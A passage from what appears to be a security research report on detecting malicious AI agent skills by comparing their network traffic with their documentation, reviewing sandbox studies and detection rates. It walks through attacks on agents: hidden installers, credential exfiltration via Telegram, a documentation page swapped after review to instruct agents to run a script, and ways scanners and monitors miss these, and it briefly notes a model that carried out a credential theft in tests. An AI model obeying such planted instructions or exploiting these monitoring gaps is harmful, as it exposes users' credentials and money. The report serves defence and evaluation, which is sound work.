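These results give a rough idea of how much the matching rule matters. The researchers counted 43.4 per cent of transfers as discrepancies when they accepted broad statements, but would have counted 99.5 per cent if they had accepted only exact ones. Skill documentation may be more precise than privacy policies, but the "Requires internet access" in some skills' frontmatter is as vague as the broad statements in the app study.

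PoliCheck also scores how vague a policy's terms are, and a defender could use the same score. It is a / (a + b), where a is the number of steps up the hierarchy from the actual recipient to the term in the policy, and b is the number of steps from that term to the top. In an invented hierarchy for skills, telemetry-sync.example belongs under "analytics provider", which belongs under "third-party service", which belongs under "any server". Documentation that mentions "our analytics provider" scores 1/3, "third-party services" scores 2/3, and only "internet access" scores 1. The defender could put endpoints with a score of 0 in D and treat the rest as partly explained discrepancies, with the explanation weaker at higher scores.

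The researchers checked 153 of PoliCheck's classifications by hand and found 139 correct, or 90.8 per cent. For omitted transfers, the class closest to a discrepancy, only 18 of 25 were correct. In most of the errors, the tool had missed a disclosure spread over several sentences or sections of a policy. A person should therefore read all of SKILL.md before calling a destination undocumented.

PoliCheck also discarded any transfer whose recipient it could not identify, and it had trouble with cloud hosts and content delivery networks. Discarding those transfers was reasonable in a survey of advertising, but a defender who did the same would miss bare IP addresses like the one in row 8.

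PoliCheck did not consider the reason for collecting the data. Duc Bui and colleagues added it in PurPliance, presented in 2021, and found mismatches between traffic and policy in 69.66 per cent of about 23,100 apps. The reason matters a good deal for skills, because a ledger company's server may be expected to receive invoices but not the user's cloud passwords.

### Language models as judges of purpose

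A language model can read the documentation, the list of discrepancies and any known facts about each host, and judge whether the skill's purpose explains the connection. Several tools for checking skills already use a model to make similar judgements about behaviour in general. In *SKILLLITE* (2026), a small model infers a skill's goal and the capabilities that the goal should require. These might include network access for a skill that deploys software but not for one that processes documents. The tool passes unexpected behaviour on for further examination rather than treating it as malicious in itself.

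OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, publishes reviews of this type. *Openclaw Egress* (2026) is a model's review of a skill that scans other skills for outbound web addresses. The model classified the code for finding network calls as "expected", given the skill's purpose. It flagged code that could save an allowlist in the user's workspace or rename and modify other skills, because the documentation emphasised a mode that only raises alerts. It rated the skill suspicious, with medium confidence. Readers can follow the argument and disagree with it, which makes the review more useful than a score alone.

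The question the model is asked affects the results. In *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a model defines what the advertised task needs, and a skill can't widen that definition by asking for more access. The system uses control runs to discard effects that the skill didn't cause, then reviews whether each remaining effect is necessary for the task. On one set of test skills, SkillSentry wrongly flagged 4.15 per cent of the harmless ones, compared with 42.85 to 53.68 per cent for scanners that had a model or an agent read the skill without running it. On another set, the best of those scanners did about as well as SkillSentry, so its advantage depends heavily on the test. The comparison also doesn't show how much the question about necessity helped, because SkillSentry also had evidence from running the skills.

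An attacker can document a plausible reason for any connection, so the model's assessment should only change a discrepancy's rank. The discrepancy should stay on the list at least until a person has confirmed the explanation.

### Behavioral Integrity Verification

In May 2026, a month before Unit 42 recommended the traffic check, Wu, Li and Liu of its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, published *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*. They compared what each of nearly 50,000 skills declares with what its files appear able to do. They did not run the skills or record any traffic.

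The method uses a fixed list of 29 capabilities in seven categories: network, file system, running programs, environment variables, encoding, credentials, and instructions that interfere with the agent. The declared set contains the capabilities that appear in a skill's metadata, such as its description and structured fields, and the actual set contains those in its code and instructions. Conventional programs parse the structured fields and the code, and Claude Opus 4.6 reads the prose. The model must support each capability it reports with a quotation from the skill. A filter that checks whether the quoted words appear in the skill rejects 5.7 per cent of the model's claims.

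The researchers then compare the sets of actual and declared capabilities and count both undeclared capabilities and unused declarations as deviations. For Python, the method can also follow data through a program, for example from a password file to a network call. For JavaScript and shell scripts, it can do this only within a single file.

| Measure | Headline result | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
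| Skills with a deviation | 80.0% of 49,943 | 91.0% if one counts every skill separately and includes deviations that fitted none of the study's 137 groups |
| Deviations due to oversight | 81.1% of the 163,754 classified | 80.1% without the 8,004 that the classifier could not decide |
| Deviations due to hostile intent | 18.9% of the 163,754 classified | 19.9% without the same 8,004 |
| Detection of malicious skills | F1 of 0.949 on 906 skills | 0.68 on the part of the test that used real malware |

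The 80.0 per cent figure is not the share of skills that contact undocumented servers, for three reasons. First, only 135,187 of the 250,706 deviations are undeclared capabilities. The other 115,519 are capabilities that were declared but never used, which could not cause a discrepancy in traffic. Second, many of the undeclared capabilities, such as reading files, do not involve the network. Third, the method treats the instructions in SKILL.md as behaviour, whereas they count as documentation for D. If the weather skill's description omits the network but its instructions name api.weather.example, the method may report undeclared network access even though D contains that server.

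The largest difference is that the method compares kinds of capability. Its network category has four kinds: web requests, other outbound connections, inbound connections, and downloading a program to run. A skill that has declared web requests can send them to any server without causing a deviation. The method's analysis of data flows does not record destinations, a limitation stated in the paper. The declaration check in *Scan Before You Install* (2026) covers only four kinds of access, one of which is the network. SkillGuard's permissions have the same weakness, as Gao and colleagues confirmed in their own tests.

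When the PoliCheck researchers repeated their analysis without considering who received the data, they wrongly cleared transfers in up to 38.4 per cent of the apps. The figure can't be applied to skills, but it is a strong reason to compare hosts as well as capabilities.

The split between oversight and hostile intent should also be read with some caution. Fifteen rules classified 45.9 per cent of the grouped deviations, and a language model classified the rest. The rules attribute unused declarations to oversight unless an earlier rule applies, and this raises the oversight share. If every hostile label belonged to an undeclared capability, about 31 per cent of undeclared capabilities (roughly 30,900 of 99,202) would be labelled hostile. Wu and colleagues report 37 per cent for undeclared network access. Two people checked a sample of 150 deviations and mostly agreed with the claims about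 capabilities, but nobody checked the intent labels.

Those labels imply that 8.8 per cent of the skills are malicious. Liu and colleagues, who ran suspicious skills and reviewed the results by hand, confirmed that 0.16 per cent of the skills in two other catalogues were malicious. The samples differ and the lower figure is a minimum, but a gap that wide suggests that the classifier attributes hostile intent to too many skills.

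Even so, the finding that most deviations are oversights is plausible, so the right response to a discrepancy will often be to correct the documentation. But an honest mistake can still break an organisation's rules. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) found skills that three scanners and ClawHub's own reviewer all rated clean, but whose documentation contained instructions for the agent to do things that common security controls prohibit.

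The order of the classifier's rules is also useful for ranking. The last rule treats words associated with telemetry as a sign of legitimate usage tracking, but an earlier rule labels credential access combined with outbound traffic as credential theft. If invoice-helper's script had read the cloud credentials, the rules would have classified its connection to telemetry-sync.example as credential theft, despite the word "telemetry" in the domain name.

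For the detection test, a language model judged each of 906 skills using the list of deviations. A fixed rule overruled the model if the evidence of danger was strong enough. The method flagged 92.8 per cent of the malicious skills (its recall), and 97.2 per cent of its flags were correct (its precision). But 360 of the 404 malicious skills were synthetic attacks that the researchers generated with other groups' published methods. Of the 44 real ones, the method caught 28. Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 0.68 on that part of the test, compared with 0.47 for the same model without the list of deviations and 0.26 for a rule-based scanner.

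The pptx skill from Liu and colleagues' collection declared only file access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both called it safe, and Sonnet explained that the skill needed its encoded code for its "core functionality". Under the fixed rule, the evidence from the code overruled both models. The traffic check would have flagged this skill more easily, provided that someone ran it and the hidden code worked, because its D was empty and it was connecting to a bare IP address twice a minute.

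### How many alerts are real

False alarms make up a larger share of the alerts when malicious skills are rarer than the roughly 8 per cent that Koi found on ClawHub in February. In an illustrative set of 1,000 skills, 10 are malicious. If the check flags 9 of those 10 and 20 per cent of the 990 benign skills (198), the defender receives 207 alerts, of which about 4 per cent are real. If the check still flags 9 malicious skills but only 2 per cent of the benign ones, the defender receives about 29 alerts, of which about 31 per cent are real.

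In general, if p is the share of skills that are malicious, r the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

share of alerts that are real = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Without a trial of the traffic check, both rates have to be assumed. The f values of 20 and 2 per cent are realistic for skill scanners, since in the 906-skill test the rule-based scanner flagged 18.1 per cent of the benign skills and Wu and colleagues' method flagged 2.2 per cent. The r value of 90 per cent may be too high, because Liu and colleagues found undocumented behaviour of any kind in only 115 of their 157 malicious skills, and undocumented endpoints made up 47.2 per cent of the instances of such behaviour.

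The value of p depends on the marketplace and on how thoroughly someone has examined it. The next table keeps r at 90 per cent and sets p in turn to Liu and colleagues' confirmed share, the illustrative 1 per cent, and Koi's 8 per cent.

| Malicious skills | Alerts that are real if f is 20% | Alerts that are real if f is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 0.7% | 7% |
| 1% | 4% | 31% |
| 8% | 28% | 80% |

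Catching the tenth malicious skill in the original example would hardly change the share of alerts that are correct, because 10 of 208 is still under 5 per cent. Reducing false alarms matters far more to the people reading the alerts. At half an hour per alert, going from 207 alerts to 29 would cut the review time from more than 100 hours to less than 15.

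## What tests of running skills have found

Several research groups have run skills in sandboxes and recorded their behavior. None tested the exact check that Unit 42 recommends, but their results help estimate its detection and false-alarm rates. The results also show that a malicious skill can get through a test without contacting any outside server.

### From 98,380 skills to 157

Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two registries that index skills hosted on GitHub. They searched the files for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that reads API keys, and ran only the 4,287 skills that matched at least one.

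Each skill ran in its own container, which held fake API keys and fake keys for remote servers. A language model read the skill's description and wrote a typical request, an unusual one and a hostile one. The researchers ran each skill three to five times with varied requests and a limit of 60 seconds. They looked for four kinds of evidence:

- The fake credentials left for an outside server.
- The skill connected to an undocumented domain or sent data unexpectedly.
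- The skill decoded hidden code as it ran.
- The skill tried to obtain administrator rights.

At least one of these appeared for 762 skills. Two researchers then independently reviewed each skill's logs and code and compared its documented functions with its observed behaviour. They confirmed a skill as malicious only if both rated that verdict at least "probable".

| Stage | Skills | Share of the previous stage |
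|---|---|---|
| Collected | 98,380 | |
| Matched a suspicious pattern | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Produced evidence when run | 762 | 17.8% |
| Confirmed as malicious | 157 | 20.6% |

About one in five flagged skills was therefore malicious. The traffic check might do better or worse, because only the second kind of evidence resembles it and the paper doesn't break down the 762 by kind of evidence. The 762 would also include any skill that asked for administrator rights but never used the network.

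The ratio also depends heavily on one publisher, who published 85 of the 157 confirmed skills. Those 85 skills impersonated 85 brands using a single template, which contained the claim that credentials were "never transmitted" even though the skill fetched and ran a script from an outside server. Without them, the researchers would have confirmed 72 of 677 flagged skills, or about one in nine.

Most of the 605 flagged skills that the reviewers did not confirm were legitimate security tools, such as credential managers and programs that test a network's defences. Such tools will also be difficult to check by their traffic, because a network-testing skill, like a web-research skill, has no fixed destinations to document.

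These 605 skills give a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. If all 4,130 unconfirmed candidates were harmless, the test wrongly flagged 14.6 per cent of them, within the range of 2 to 20 per cent used in the earlier examples. The rate for ordinary skills is probably lower, because these candidates already looked suspicious. Of the other 94,093 skills, the researchers ran only a small sample, to test the method.

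Liu and colleagues reviewed a sample of 413 unconfirmed candidates and classified 93.2 per cent as dormant malware, meaning that the skill contained harmful code that the test did not trigger. If the same share held for all 4,130 unconfirmed candidates, there would be about another 3,850 malicious skills, nearly 25 times the number confirmed.

That is hard to believe, because only 4.9 per cent of the sample were legitimate tools, which would be about 200 of the 4,130, yet the researchers describe most of the 605 flagged skills (at least 303) as legitimate. Some of the patterns used to select candidates are also very broad, including one that matches ordinary web requests to outside addresses. It is safer to treat 157 as a minimum count of malicious skills, with an unknown number missed. In 1.9 per cent of the sample, the reviewers found attacks that needed more than one session to take effect,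 which a single short test can't reveal.

The paper also reports a precision of 99.6 per cent, much higher than the ratio of one in five, but this figure is for the whole procedure, including the human review, on a separate set of 300 skills. The set contained 150 malicious skills from the 157 that the procedure had already confirmed, and 150 harmless skills that had matched no suspicious pattern. It left out difficult cases like the 605, so the figure is a poor guide to how many of a monitor's alerts would be real.

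### Whether undocumented behaviour is the best signal

Liu and colleagues call comparing documentation with behaviour "the single highest-yield detection heuristic". None of the other studies endorses the idea behind the traffic check as strongly. Their main evidence is that 73.2 per cent of the confirmed malicious skills did something undocumented, while only 9.5 per cent contained disguised code.

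This is good evidence that the comparison can find malicious skills, but it doesn't cover harmless ones. The researchers argue that honest developers have no reason to hide what a skill does. But in the Metano study, most developers who declared any tools left some out, so undocumented behaviour may be common in harmless skills too.

The 73.2 per cent may also be too high. An undocumented connection was one of the four kinds of evidence that could send a skill to the reviewers, which may partly explain why so many confirmed skills had undocumented behaviour. A malicious skill that produced none of the four could not be confirmed.

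Undocumented behaviour was also more common in more sophisticated attacks, ranging from none of the basic ones to all of the advanced ones. This is partly because the researchers counted a skill as basic only if it had no undocumented behaviour, and as advanced only if it had some.

### Confirming a known attack from its traffic

Guo and colleagues used network records to build MalSkillBench, a collection of 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills for testing scanners. Real attackers wrote 703 of the malicious skills, and 27 came from the test suites of existing scanners. The researchers generated the other 3,214 with a language model, including each one only after a test showed that its attack worked.

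Each generated skill comes with a list of what its attack should do. For a skill meant to steal data, the list might include the domain collector.example, the path of a credentials file and a command. An agent then runs the skill in a container for up to six minutes while a monitor records the system calls of the agent and every program it starts. The test searches this record for the listed files and commands, and for DNS lookups of the listed domains or connections to them. It ignores the agent's traffic to its model provider, much as the traffic check removes the platform baseline (B). A language model also reviews a summary of the record, in case the attack differed slightly from the list.

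An attack passes if the test confirms at least one expected behaviour. A network match means that at least one domain is in both E, the set the attack should contact, and O, the set observed. The traffic check is harder because the defender has no E and must investigate each discrepancy to find out whether it matters.

The test confirmed 94.5 per cent of the attacks entirely in code and 91.9 per cent of those that combined code with instructions to the agent. The typical confirmed attack of either type left six or seven matching pieces of evidence, although the paper doesn't separate network evidence from files and commands. An attack may have gone unconfirmed because it didn't work, not because the monitor missed it, so these percentages are not detection rates.

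For attacks made only of instructions, the test used the agent's written reply instead of its traffic. An attack counted as confirmed if the agent obeyed the instructions or if it recognised them as malicious and refused. These attacks make up 1,300 of the generated skills in MalSkillBench, or 40 per cent, and a defender could not assume that any of them would produce an undocumented connection.

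### What the scanner results mean for a trial of the check

Guo and colleagues then tried nine scanners in 12 configurations. They don't describe any of these as running the skills. The results show how much the choice of test skills can change a tool's apparent quality, but they don't measure traffic monitoring.

| Scanner | Caught, of all 3,944 malicious skills | Caught, of the 703 real ones | Flagged, of 4,000 harmless skills |
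|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% | 15.5% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 0.1% |

VirusTotal looks excellent on the real skills and poor on the full collection because 609 of the 703 real skills tried to install malware, and VirusTotal recognised nearly all of those. It caught only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials. Two accounts had published 81 per cent of the real skills, so a test that used only real skills would mostly measure how well a tool recognises the work of two publishers.

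A trial of the traffic check on the same 703 skills would have a similar problem. In 86.3 per cent of them, the attacker told the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite, as in ClawHavoc. The result would therefore depend largely on whether the check counted connections the installed program made later.

Sentry's scanner, in its full mode, performed best overall. It caught 98.4 per cent of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 of the 4,000 harmless ones, or 23.4 per cent. A skill's files are often not enough to tell whether it is malicious, which is a good reason to run it and see what it does.

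### Following the data as well as the destination

*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that scanners that only read files can miss disguised attacks. It also presents SkillDetonate, a tool that runs a skill in a sandbox and tracks where sensitive data goes. The tool works in three steps.

1. When the agent or a script opens a sensitive file, such as one containing cloud credentials, SkillDetonate supplies a unique marker in place of the contents.
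2. It follows the marked data through the agent's conversation and from one program or file to the next. If a program has read marked data, the tool treats any file that the program writes afterwards as marked too, so compressing or encrypting the data doesn't break the trail.
3. It raises an alert if marked data reaches a server that is not on the defender's list of trusted destinations.

A separate rule covers programs from untrusted sources and changes to files outside permitted folders.

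Suppose invoice-helper, the example skill that documents only api.ledger.example, ran in this sandbox and contacted telemetry-sync.example. SkillDetonate would raise an alert if the skill's script sent the user's cloud credentials there, but sending only a count of processed invoices would not trigger the data rule. The traffic check would list a discrepancy in both cases, and an investigator would have to find out what the script had sent.

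SkillDetonate doesn't use a skill's documentation to decide which servers to trust, but a defender could add the documented endpoints (D) to the trusted list. Without them, a legitimate skill might trigger an alert by sending its API key to its own service.

| Test | Original skills | Two disguised versions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks detected | 98.0% | 96.7% and 95.3% | 96.7% |
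| Real malicious skills detected | 87.6% | 83.8% and 90.5% | 87.3% |
| Harmless skills flagged | 2.0% | 4.0% and 0.0% | 2.0% |

Ji and colleagues used 622 of the 703 real malicious skills from MalSkillBench. They left out the other 81 because they could not reproduce those skills' attacks in a Linux sandbox. A defender with the same sandbox would still encounter those skills. If all 81 counted as misses, the detection rate for the original versions would fall from 87.6 to about 78 per cent.

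The 2 per cent false-alarm rate comes from a small test, with three false alarms among 150 harmless entries (50 skills in three versions each). The skills came from the synthetic benchmark, not from a sample of those people install. Popular skills that use many online services might well produce more false alarms.

The most useful result for the traffic check comes from a version of SkillDetonate that judged a skill only by its final action, such as a connection to an untrusted server, and did not follow the data. The last column of the next table assumes that 1 per cent of skills are malicious.

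| Version | Synthetic attacks detected | Harmless skills flagged | Alerts that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the data | 96.7% | 2.0% | 33% |
| Judges only the final action | 95.8% | 16.0% | 6% |

Tracking the data hardly affected detection, but it cut false alarms from 24 to 3. Many harmless skills open a sensitive file or contact an outside server, but far fewer send the file's contents to the server. This supports ranking a discrepancy first if the same process had just read credentials. The traffic check compares destinations with the documentation and doesn't look for unauthorised file changes, so the 16 per cent figure is not an estimate for it.

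SkillDetonate took an average of 153 seconds per skill, while Cisco's scanner, which reads files, took 21 seconds. The longer time is acceptable for a test that runs once before installation.

In most of the real attacks that the test missed, the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't act on it, so there was nothing to detect. Other attacks needed a server that no longer existed or an account that the researchers had not set up, and a few ran past the 15-minute limit.

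### A malicious skill that sent nothing

*Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) tests a skill by having a language model identify its risky parts and write a realistic task that should exercise them. The task comes with any files it needs, which might include fake credentials. An OpenClaw agent carries out the task in a sandbox with only that skill enabled, and an evaluator judges the record of what the agent did. In one case, the agent declined to cooperate with an attack.

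One test skill, report-brief-sync, was presented as a way to summarise report notes and prepare them for colleagues. The agent was told to read the documentation and run the script. It opened SKILL.md, the script and a helper program. Under certain conditions, the helper would have read the file containing the agent's login details and sent it to a remote server. The agent noticed this and refused to run either program, and the record contains no network request.

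The traffic check records no network traffic in this run, so it finds no discrepancy with the documentation, and report-brief-sync passes with the same result as an honest summarising tool. Lan and Xiao classified the skill as "harmful blocked" because their evaluator could also use the agent's refusal and the code that the agent had read.

In Datadog's tests of a credential-stealing skill, one Claude model refused and a later one carried out the theft. A run with no network traffic is therefore evidence only about the model and task tested. The defender should record the model, the task and the version of the skill, and read the conversation for refusals. If the agent refused because it found code that steals credentials, the skill has failed the review whatever the network log contains.

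In *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) apply a stricter rule. They first have a language model look for suspicious skills, then run those that a marketplace scanner has also flagged. They reclassify a skill from "suspicious" to "malicious" only if the log contains a specific harmful action. Under this rule, report-brief-sync would have remained "suspicious". The rule is reasonable for publicly accusing a skill's author, but too strict for deciding whether to install the skill.

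Overall, Lan and Xiao's method caught 44 of 50 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 4 of 50 harmless ones, for an accuracy of 90 per cent. Lan and Xiao report an accuracy of 77 per cent for the best file scanner, but its reported detection and false-alarm rates work out to 79 per cent, so their method's lead is probably 11 percentage points, not 13. The choice of tasks also mattered. When the researchers removed the method's stored knowledge of common attacks, detection fell from 88 to 82 per cent and false alarms rose from 8 to 16 per cent.

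A defender couldn't expect the same figures from a network log. Only 12 of the 50 malicious skills are in the paper's category for network or credential theft, and others misuse payment accounts, email or private files. The sandbox also replaced some outside services with stand-ins, such as a fake Gmail command. If a skill used that command to send a private file, the method could record the attempt even though no email left the machine.

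### Precedents from voice assistants and software builds

Voice assistants had add-ons called skills before AI agents did. A voice skill's code often runs on its developer's server, where outsiders can't read it, so researchers have to judge the skill by its behaviour. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested skills this way on a large scale in *SkillExplorer* and found 68 that kept listening to users' private conversations after being told to stop.

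Running a skill can thus expose a difference between what users expect and what it does, even without access to its code. But the evidence came from the skill's responses, and a list of the servers contacted might not have revealed the eavesdropping. A voice assistant normally sends audio to its maker's servers, so a skill that eavesdrops and one that doesn't can produce connections to the same servers.

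The closer precedent comes from software builds, the automated processes that turn source code into a finished program. In March 2025, attackers altered tj-actions/changed-files, a ready-made build step used by many projects on GitHub, to expose those projects' secrets. StepSecurity, which sells monitoring for builds, says its product detected the compromise because an unexpected destination appeared in build traffic. This is the vendor's own account and should be treated as unverified.

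If the account is right, the basic idea behind the proposed check has already worked against a real attack in software in use. Builds are easier to monitor than agents, though. A build repeats nearly the same steps every time, so its past traffic is a good guide to what it should contact, whereas an agent may open different sites for every request.

### From sandbox tests to everyday monitoring

The skill studies are mostly tests that someone could run before installing a skill, whereas Unit 42 recommends monitoring the skill after installation. Conditions before and after installation differ in ways that could make the check's results better or worse.

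| | In the sandbox tests | In ordinary use | Likely effect on the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes per skill | Weeks or months | More chances to record a delayed attack, and more harmless connections to explain |
| Requests | Written or chosen by researchers | Whatever users need | Real work may set off code that a test missed |
| Other software | Often one skill at a time | Several skills and a busy machine | Harder to link a connection to a skill |
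| Credentials | Fake | Real | An alert may come after the theft |
| Skills | Chosen as suspicious, or already labelled | Mostly harmless | A larger share of alerts are false |
| Version | Fixed | Changes with updates | The defender may catch an attack that arrives in an update |

The methods for recording traffic carry over well to a working machine, because the same sensors work in a container and on a laptop, but the percentages do not. For example, SkillDetonate's 2 per cent false-alarm rate comes from short runs in which the tool could replace every sensitive file with a marker. It can't do that on a working machine, where a legitimate skill needs its real API key.

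None of these studies reports how often comparing an installed skill's endpoints with its documentation would raise true or false alarms in everyday use. The Metano study, by Pandey and colleagues, lists monitoring after installation as future work.

For the first part of such a trial, researchers could build D for the 4,000 harmless skills already in MalSkillBench, run them with ordinary requests and count those with at least one discrepancy. Testing more skills would give a tighter upper limit on the false-alarm rate. If n harmless skills produced no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. That is 2 per cent for 150 skills and less than 0.1 per cent for 4,000.

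The second part would have to follow installed skills for months. An organisation could measure detection without exposing anyone to malware by installing harmless test skills that contact an undocumented server it controls, then counting how many the check finds.

Such a trial should report false alarms per week as well as per skill, because they accumulate. Suppose a harmless skill has a 1 per cent chance each week of contacting a new undocumented server, perhaps because a library changed or a user tried a new function. If the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41 per cent. A six-minute sandbox test would almost never reveal this, but an organisation with 100 such skills installed could expect about one new false alarm a week.

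## Harmful behaviour that the comparison misses

A skill can do harm even when its network traffic matches its documentation. Some of the harmful skills in Unit 42's report would have passed the comparison, so the report is a good first test of its recommendation.

### The five skills in Unit 42's report

Unit 42 doesn't report running the check on the five skills it found. The verdicts below are this report's interpretation of the skills' documentation and Unit 42's account. They assume a monitor that covers the whole machine, not just the agent's programs.

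| Skill | Endpoints in the documentation | Endpoint involved in the harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI TradingView Assistant for macOS | A page on rentry.co | A server at a bare IP address | Discrepancy |
| AI Indicators for TradingView Setup Assistant | The same page | The same server | Discrepancy |
| omnicogg | Reddit, Steam, Spotify and other services | A server whose address is encoded in the README | Discrepancy, if encoded text doesn't count as documentation |
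| money-radar | laosji.net | laosji.net | Pass |
| letssendit | letssendit.fun | letssendit.fun, and a payment server that the user chooses | Pass, with one harmless-looking discrepancy |

TradingView is a service for charting financial markets. ClawHub's *AI TradingView Assistant for macOS* skill gives much sensible advice, such as practising without real money and never pasting passwords into a terminal. It also sends Mac users to a page on rentry.co, a public text-sharing site, to "activate" the assistant. ClawHub's *AI Indicators for TradingView Setup Assistant* sends them to the same page in the same words. The page contained a command that downloaded a data-stealing program from another server that neither skill mentions. The download is therefore a discrepancy, although the visit to rentry.co matches the documentation.

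Linking the download to the skill could be difficult. Unit 42 describes the agent following the page's instructions, but both skills tell the agent to send the user to the page. If the user copied the command, the browser opened the page and the terminal made the second connection, both outside the agent's process tree. Searching the installed skills for the command would find nothing, because the command appeared only on the page. The defender would have to notice that the browser had opened a documented page just before the terminal ran the command. ClawHub's audit of the first skill noted a similar problem, that it could not assess activation instructions hosted outside the skill's files.

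The omnicogg skill offered a single interface to several online services, which ClawHub's *OmniCog* lists by name. *Anatomy of a Deception* (Cohen, 2026) describes a README of about 22 megabytes, nearly all padding, with an encoded installation command for Macs. The command fetched a script from a server that does not appear in the visible documentation. Hardly anyone can read an encoded address, especially in a file large enough to crash a browser, so the server is not in the documented set (D) and a connection to it is a discrepancy.

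An automatic extractor could easily add the malware's server to D by mistake. ClawHub's *OmniCog* (2026), an audit dated 13 February, describes the encoded command and warns that it fetches a script from an IP address. (Cohen writes that ClawHub's scanner missed the command completely, but this audit contradicts that claim.) If an extractor decoded the text in the same way and added every address to D, the comparison would not flag traffic to the malware's server.

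In all three cases the malware came from a bare IP address, so a DNS log alone would not have shown the download. According to Unit 42, omnicogg used a server already known from the ClawHavoc campaign, and an ordinary list of malicious addresses would have been enough to catch it. The TradingView skills used a new server, so the comparison would have been more useful there.

The other two skills pass because their documentation lists the servers. The money-radar skill recommended banks, brokerages and cryptocurrency exchanges to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Each time someone used it, the agent first had to fetch a product list from laosji.net. That address is in SKILL.md, so the connection matches D.

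letssendit organised groups of agents to launch a cryptocurrency token. Its documentation, ClawHub's *let's send it*, gives letssendit.fun and the paths that agents should call there, and a copy of the file, Implexa's *Let's Send It*, shows the same domain in the frontmatter. Each launch had 40 places, which cost between 1.5 and 3 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. The documentation promised that an escrow would hold the money until all the places were full. According to Unit 42, the agents paid into the operator's wallet, and the operator then bought tokens at the lowest price before giving the agents any.

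A strict comparison would find one discrepancy, a connection to a server that the skill's documentation doesn't name. The skill requires an "RPC endpoint", a server that passes transactions to the Solana network, but leaves the user to choose it. An investigator would probably accept that explanation and clear the connection, even though the agent's money left through that server.

The check would therefore flag at most three of the five skills, and those three are all conventional malware. It would miss the two whose methods Unit 42 describes as new. Five skills are too few to estimate a detection rate.

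### What finer records can and cannot separate

The comparison uses only the observed set (O), the documented set (D) and the platform baseline (B), so it can't distinguish a harmful skill from a harmless one if all three sets are the same. More detailed records can separate some of these pairs, such as two skills that use different projects on github.com. Other pairs stay identical however detailed the list of destinations becomes, because the harm doesn't depend on where the skill connected.

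| Kind of miss | Documented case | What fuller network records would add |
|---|---|---|
| A documented page changes after the review | AIR's test skill | The new content, if the monitor keeps or hashes responses |
| A legitimate service carries stolen data | Telegram and postmark-mcp | Often the account, path or recipient |
| The harm needs no new connection | money-radar and letssendit | Little or nothing |
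| Nothing has yet triggered the behaviour | The early versions of postmark-mcp | Nothing before the trigger, and often a discrepancy after it |
| The author documents the hostile endpoint | money-radar | Nothing, because the endpoint matches D |

Encrypted traffic limits how much of this extra detail a defender can collect.

### A documented page that changes after the review

In June 2026 the security firm AIR described an experiment with a skill called brand-landingpage, which interviewed users about their brand and built a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR got the skill accepted into a GitHub collection, so that the collection's roughly 36,000 stars counted in the skill's favour, and then advertised it on Instagram. The skill told the agent to install Stitch's software by following the documentation at stitch-design.ai, a domain that AIR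 owned. Google's tool is at stitch.withgoogle.com.

At first the link led to the genuine documentation. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) examined the skill's file and the record of its acceptance on GitHub, and found no malicious line. The file contained instructions for the agent to treat the documentation as "the ground truth", install whatever was missing and spare the user the technical details. Hoppe points out that an honest author might write the same for a new piece of software. The only thing wrong was the address, which Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), an audit published on skills.sh, describes as "the vendor's domain". The audit rates the skill safe.

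AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody has confirmed this, and The Hacker News notes that AIR was launching its own skill marketplace. Public counters show a similar number of installs, with 25,400 on Claude Marketplaces' *brand-landingpage* and 27,500 on skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026). But AIR counted agents by the email addresses the script sent back, so its figure would mean about one reporting agent for every install. This is hard to believe, since some people install a skill and never use it.

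There is better evidence for the method than for the number. Hoppe found that the skill's file was still online in September and contained the look-alike address. Three weeks before AIR's report, the security firm Trail of Bits had also got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and the three scanners on skills.sh.

If a defender had listed stitch-design.ai in D as the source of installation instructions, the check would have passed visits to the page both before and after the change. A script on another server would have produced a discrepancy, but one on the same domain would not have.

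The best defence is to treat any page whose instructions the agent follows as part of the skill. The reviewer saves a copy of the page and its hash, and the monitor compares each later version with the saved one. The monitor should use the response that the agent received, because a server can send different pages to different visitors. Capturing that response requires a decrypting proxy or a log of the agent's tool results.

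Legitimate documentation changes often, so these comparisons will raise many false alarms. The organisation can handle installation instructions more simply by keeping its own copy of the page or installing the software itself from the vendor's site. Anyone who had looked up that site for Stitch would have noticed the wrong address before an agent used the skill.

### A legitimate service that carries stolen data

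Unit 42 describes a group of Polymarket skills, separate from the two Koi found, that stole the private keys of cryptocurrency wallets. The skills sent the keys through the Telegram Bot API, which lets programs send messages from automated accounts (bots) on Telegram. Every bot uses the same domain, whoever owns it.

The comparison flags a connection to Telegram if the skill's documentation doesn't mention Telegram, but not if the documentation offers price alerts by Telegram. In that case, the defender needs to know whose bot the skill used. The URL path contains the bot's token, a secret that identifies the bot, so a proxy that decrypts the traffic can show whether the bot is the user's. The proxy should store only a hash of the token, because anyone who finds the token in a log can control the bot.

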